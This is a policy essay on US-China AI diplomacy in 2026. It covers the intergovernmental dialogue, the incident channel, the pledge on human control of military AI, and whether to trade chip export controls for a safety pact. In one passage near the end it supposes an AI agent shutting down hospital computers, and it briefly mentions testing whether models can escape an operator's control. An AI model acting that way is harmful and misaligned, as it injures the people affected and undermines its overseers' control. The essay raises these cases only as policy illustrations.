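An earlier round of US-China talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. The United States sent technical experts, China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). The paper traces the revival of talks to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic, an American AI developer, announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that the company would not release the model publicly. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could protect their systems, but none were Chinese.

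After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would agree on practices for keeping powerful models away from "nonstate actors", such as criminals and terrorists. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue.

China's Commerce Ministry said the first session took place during September's trade talks, under the existing trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) names Vice-Premier He Lifeng, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. All three were there mainly to negotiate over trade.

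At the end of Xi's state visit that week, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's name for AI. The dialogue would meet again by November, and the two countries would set up a channel for handling AI incidents. According to Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), China announced the same two steps but called the technology artificial intelligence. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

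The two governments disagree about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026)). Guo said on 28 September that China was willing to keep talking but wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance (Xinhua's *China to maintain communication with US through AI dialogue* (2026), in Japanese).

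### What did the leaders agree on AI in Shenzhen?

On 10 November, nine days before the leaders met again, Bessent said the United States expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

After the meeting, Bessent described a different result. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said the limits on chips would stay and that Washington had curtailed remote access.

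The Chinese account is more general than the American one. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's view, not as a joint commitment, and mentions neither military AI nor chip controls. The accounts are compatible, but only the American one describes a military agreement.

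Bessent's wording also leaves the scope of the understanding unclear. He referred first to "any military decisions" and then to major operations. If an officer ordered an attack and a swarm of drones then picked its own targets, that would meet a rule that a human must launch every major operation, but not a rule that a human must take part in every decision. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

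President Joe Biden and Xi set a precedent in 2024 when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither government made its restraint depend on the other's. Each thought the policy was sensible for its own reasons, and they negotiated only when and how to announce it. Neither account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions a separate session of the AI dialogue, although the two governments had planned one for November.

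### Offering chips for a safety pact

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, supported the chip controls when they were new. He changed his mind after a book tour of China in 2026, where he had about 30 conversations on AI and people often raised safety unprompted. He told The Wire China, a news magazine, that he would not give up the controls unilaterally. But if loosening or removing them helped secure a safety agreement with China, "that would be a trade worth considering".

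Mallaby bases his proposal on the Cold War effort to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, which the United States and the Soviet Union both supported despite their rivalry. The US and Chinese governments would each review advanced models before release, much as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines. Developers would also stop publishing the weights of the most dangerous models, since anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards. Mallaby expects other countries to follow because none has a complete AI industry independent of both the United States and China.

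An agreement on published weights would be fairly easy to check. If a Chinese company posted a banned model online, American officials could download it the same day. They would find it harder to tell whether a government reviewer in Beijing had tested a model properly, or whether the Chinese army was using an unreleased one.

Mallaby's interviewer raised a good objection, that China might restrict its most powerful models anyway. One Chinese chief executive had already told Mallaby that he wasn't sure how much longer his company could keep publishing its weights. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose there is a 50% chance that China would stop publishing dangerous models without a pact, and a 70% chance with one. If stopping is worth 100 points to the United States, the pact adds:

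(0.7 − 0.5) × 100 = 20 points

The United States should then give up no more than 20 points' worth of chips, even though the restriction is worth 100. Mallaby answers that China might ban dangerous models at home but still let companies publish them abroad, where they would mostly harm others. A pact that also covered models released abroad could therefore secure limits that China would not adopt out of self-interest.

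China could also keep the chips and resume publishing models after a year, so Washington would do better to offer remote access to the chips or deliver them in small instalments. Beijing might not want the offer, since it has been blocking most of the H200s that Washington approved.

Defining what a pact would ban is also difficult. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who debated the idea with Mallaby, thinks the nuclear comparison is weak because a warhead looks quite different from a civilian reactor. The same AI model, however, can repair a hospital's software or attack it.

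### Would a larger American lead make cooperation easier?

Chris McGuire, who worked on the chip controls in the Biden White House, would pair safety talks with tighter controls that "expand the U.S. lead in AI as much as possible", according to the news site Domino Theory. He thinks China sees America's wish to talk as a chance to extract concessions. With a larger lead, the United States could write the rules it thought best and then press China to adopt them.

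Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in a May 2026 policy memo. It argued that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would rush out products with less testing, and both governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the question because it competes with Chinese developers. This doesn't make its argument wrong, but it is a reason to seek independent evidence.

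Bessent agrees that the lead matters. He told CNBC in May that he did not think the two countries would be "having the same discussions" if China were far ahead. He also said the United States would put its best practices and values into AI rules and "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

That remark shows the difficulty with McGuire's plan. A Chinese official might see rules written by the country that leads in AI and controls access to the best chips as a way to keep China behind. If both countries froze their AI development, the American lead would remain, so China should want a freeze less the further it falls behind. McGuire wants an agreement that puts some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. China might well ask what it would get in return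 for accepting the larger share of the constraints.

Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, criticised Anthropic's memo for not explaining how deeper safety talks would survive tighter controls. He wrote that publicly blaming Chinese progress on loopholes and "illicit extraction" would make technical dialogue "harder, not easier". This seems plausible, particularly for technical exchanges, because a Chinese engineer who described a weakness in a model's safeguards would have to worry that American officials would use the information to justify the next restriction.

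McGuire can answer that tighter controls have not stopped the talks. In Shenzhen, Xi still called for closer coordination on AI risks just after Washington announced the remote-access rule. But Triolo claimed only that dialogue would become harder. A leader can repeat a general statement about human control during a dispute over chips, but exchanging test methods takes specialists months of work. Whether those specialists meet will test Triolo's argument.

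### Keeping the safety talks separate

MacCarthy and Schonander would avoid trading chip controls for a safety agreement. They want officials and technical experts from both countries to meet regularly and share what they know about a short list of risks: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Neither side would give anything up in return for action by the other. They explicitly reject giving China better chips in exchange for restrictions on its open models.

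MacCarthy and Schonander would also bar American officials from using the talks to hold back Chinese AI. Chinese companies publish most of their models, and the two expect Beijing to treat pressure to stop as an attack on its competitiveness. Such pressure would also look inconsistent, because the Trump administration's own AI Action Plan encourages open models. Mallaby, by contrast, thinks any useful pact has to cover published model weights.

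Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment supports a similar approach, which he calls "AI safety in parallel", in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026). Each country would make its own AI safer for its own security, and the two would compare methods. Sheehan thinks a government that adopted safety measures only to obtain chips would do the work half-heartedly. If chips were all Chinese officials wanted, he writes, the Americans should walk away.

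His point is persuasive for work that depends on effort and judgement, because a laboratory can run a required test badly and still report having run it. It is less persuasive for a simple, visible action such as not publishing a model's weights, which has the same effect whatever the motive.

Keeping chip controls separate from AI safety also depends on both governments. So far they have discussed AI within the trade talks, with Bessent leading for the United States on both, so a Chinese negotiator who wants to link chips to safety can raise them together. Purely voluntary talks may also do too little. Sheehan accepts that his approach could prove insufficient as the technology develops, in which case the two countries would need to adapt quickly.

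McGuire supports tighter controls, but according to MacCarthy and Schonander, he too wants the dialogue to leave out export controls. Of these analysts, only Mallaby would negotiate over the chip controls.

### How far do the controls slow Chinese AI?

Mallaby thinks the controls slow China "a bit" and estimates that Chinese developers are six months behind. If so, the United States would give up little by loosening the controls. McGuire replies that China's shortage of chips will matter more as AI needs more computing power, so the gap should widen.

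Mallaby's six-month figure is his own judgement, and even an exact measurement of the gap would not show what the controls had achieved, because that depends on how far behind China would be without them. If China would be four months behind anyway, the controls have added two months, whereas if it would have drawn level, they have added all six.

How far a six-month delay sets a developer back also depends on how fast models are improving. If the length of the tasks that the best models can complete doubles every eight months, a developer six months behind has models that can handle tasks about 59% as long as the leader's. If the doubling time falls to four months, the same delay leaves it at about 35%. China could therefore remain six months behind, as Mallaby argues, while its disadvantage grows, as McGuire argues.

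China seems to be much further behind the US in chips than in models. Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips. Chinese developers have partly made up for this by renting chips abroad and by distillation, or training a model to imitate the answers of a better one. This suggests that the controls limit how much AI China can run more than how good its best models are.

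Closing off American models might change that. In June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. It later lifted the restriction on one but limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. Chinese developers cannot easily imitate a model without access to it. If they fall further behind in the next year or two, part of their earlier success probably came from distillation, and McGuire's case for the chip controls will be stronger.

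Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (February 2026) made a different argument for loosening the controls. It held that AI progress had reached a plateau, so a lead in chips would not produce a decisive lead in AI, while the controls cost American companies sales. Later results have undercut the claim of a plateau. Within two months Anthropic had a model it considered too dangerous to release, and by May Bessent expected similar "step function" gains from Google and OpenAI.

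The article drew on an argument by Tal Feldman and Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, that the United States should tighten the controls if AI was accelerating towards superintelligence. Since progress did not stall, their reasoning now supports tighter controls more than looser ones. The article also noted that the Chinese company Zhipu had built a capable coding model entirely on domestic chips, which is still a reason to doubt how well the controls work.

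### Does a narrow lead make developers hurry?

Anthropic's claim is reasonable in principle. A company can spend three months on extra tests and keep its lead only if it is more than three months ahead. Mallaby reports that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, also fears that a global race leaves too little time for safety work.

But American developers also compete with each other. Suppose one is two months ahead of its nearest American competitor and six months ahead of its nearest Chinese one. It can delay a release by about two months before someone overtakes it. If tighter controls put the Chinese company 12 months behind, the developer could still delay by only about two. A larger lead over China would allow more time for testing only if American companies also agreed to slow down, or their government made them.

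The decisions of 2026 give mixed evidence on whether a lead over China encourages caution. Anthropic held back Mythos when, by Mallaby's estimate, China was only six months behind, and released a version with safeguards two months later. A fairly narrow lead therefore did not rule out caution. According to The Straits Times, Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The United States was already ahead, so being ahead does not by itself make a government willing to regulate.

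China regulated AI while it was behind the United States. Sheehan describes its rules as the most extensive in the world and says they did not dramatically slow innovation. The early rules mainly protected the government's control of information, so they are weaker evidence of how China would handle a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

Sheehan also thinks that haste depends partly on beliefs, because leaders who know nothing about a rival's safeguards tend to assume it has none and is racing ahead. If he is right, the two sides could reduce the pressure to rush by showing each other how they test models, without changing who leads. These few decisions don't properly test either theory, but they give little support to the idea that tighter chip controls alone would make developers more careful.

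### Does Beijing demand looser controls before it will talk?

China agreed to the dialogue in May and to the incident channel in September, while the main chip controls were in force. China is therefore willing to discuss AI without the United States first loosening those controls.

Chinese officials do connect safety with how the United States treats China. Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" for developing AI to everyone's benefit, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). He also linked it to a relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", the formula Chinese leaders use for relations with Washington.

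On 16 November a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries. Mao Ning, another spokesperson, replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not form closed, exclusive circles (Yicai's *Foreign Ministry: all parties should work together on AI development and governance* (2026), in Chinese). A Chinese diplomat could easily apply the same words to chip controls.

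Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, was more conciliatory at a dinner in New York that month. He called for cooperation in science and technology and quoted a Chinese saying that the future is bright but the road is winding (iFeng's *Bessent: US to focus on "super intelligence" with China in Shenzhen* (2026), in Chinese). Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), on the May summit, credited the leaders with making the discussion of AI more pragmatic but said that "strategic competition in advanced technologies continues to intensify".

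None of these statements includes an offer to trade safety measures for chips. Beijing might still ask for looser controls before signing a binding pact, because a pact, unlike talks, would limit its own developers. No one will know whether it would ask until Washington proposes a pact.

### Measures that transfer no hardware

The two governments can reduce some of the danger without settling their dispute over chips. The table compares four ways to do so, all of which resemble Cold War confidence-building measures more than a chip sale does.

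| Measure | What it would do | What it gives the other side | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Lets one government warn or question the other during an AI emergency | Details of the incident | Agreed in September, with no public definition of an incident |
| Advance notice | Warns of a planned step that could look like an attack | Some knowledge of plans | Unclear whether the channel will carry such notices |
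| Shared testing methods | Help both countries find dangerous abilities before a model's release | Safety knowledge, perhaps with clues to building the ability | Bessent expected an exchange |
| Statement on human control | Commits leaders to keep people in charge of major military decisions | Almost nothing | Described by Bessent, without details |

An incident channel would be most useful when nobody knows who is to blame. Suppose an AI agent running in an American data centre starts shutting down hospital computers in Shanghai. Chinese officials can see where the attack comes from but not whether the US government ordered it. An American official could call to say that it was an accident and the operator was switching the agent off.

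The official's word alone would not settle the matter, because a government behind a real attack would say the same. The official could make the claim more believable by identifying the servers and giving a time by which the attack would end, since Chinese engineers could check these details. Both sides would have to decide beforehand who answers the call and what they may disclose. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that in September it was still unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. The United States had proposed covering incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan, but the two governments may disagree about which incidents do.

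A military planning a large exercise with autonomous drones could give advance notice of the dates and area, much as the Helsinki signatories announced troop manoeuvres. Giving notice of cyber operations is harder because they depend on surprise, and a company may not want to reveal when it will release a model.

Shared testing methods are the most valuable of the four and the most sensitive. Sheehan suggests comparing ways to test whether a model can design new pathogens or deliberately escape an operator's control. A detailed test can also show a developer how to build the ability being tested. He would therefore share techniques that add much more safety than capability, such as one that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. If even that seemed too risky, the experts could discuss their general approach instead.

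A government cannot take back a chip or a testing method once another country has it. But the United States gains if a Chinese laboratory uses a testing method well, because a dangerous Chinese model could harm Americans too. How much the United States gains from exporting a chip depends much more on what China chooses to do with it.

These measures would reveal little about either side's intentions, since even a hostile government would want a hotline. They can still work if both governments want to avoid an unintended conflict. The incident channel is closest to being ready for use, and Trump and Xi could agree on what counts as an incident when they meet at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
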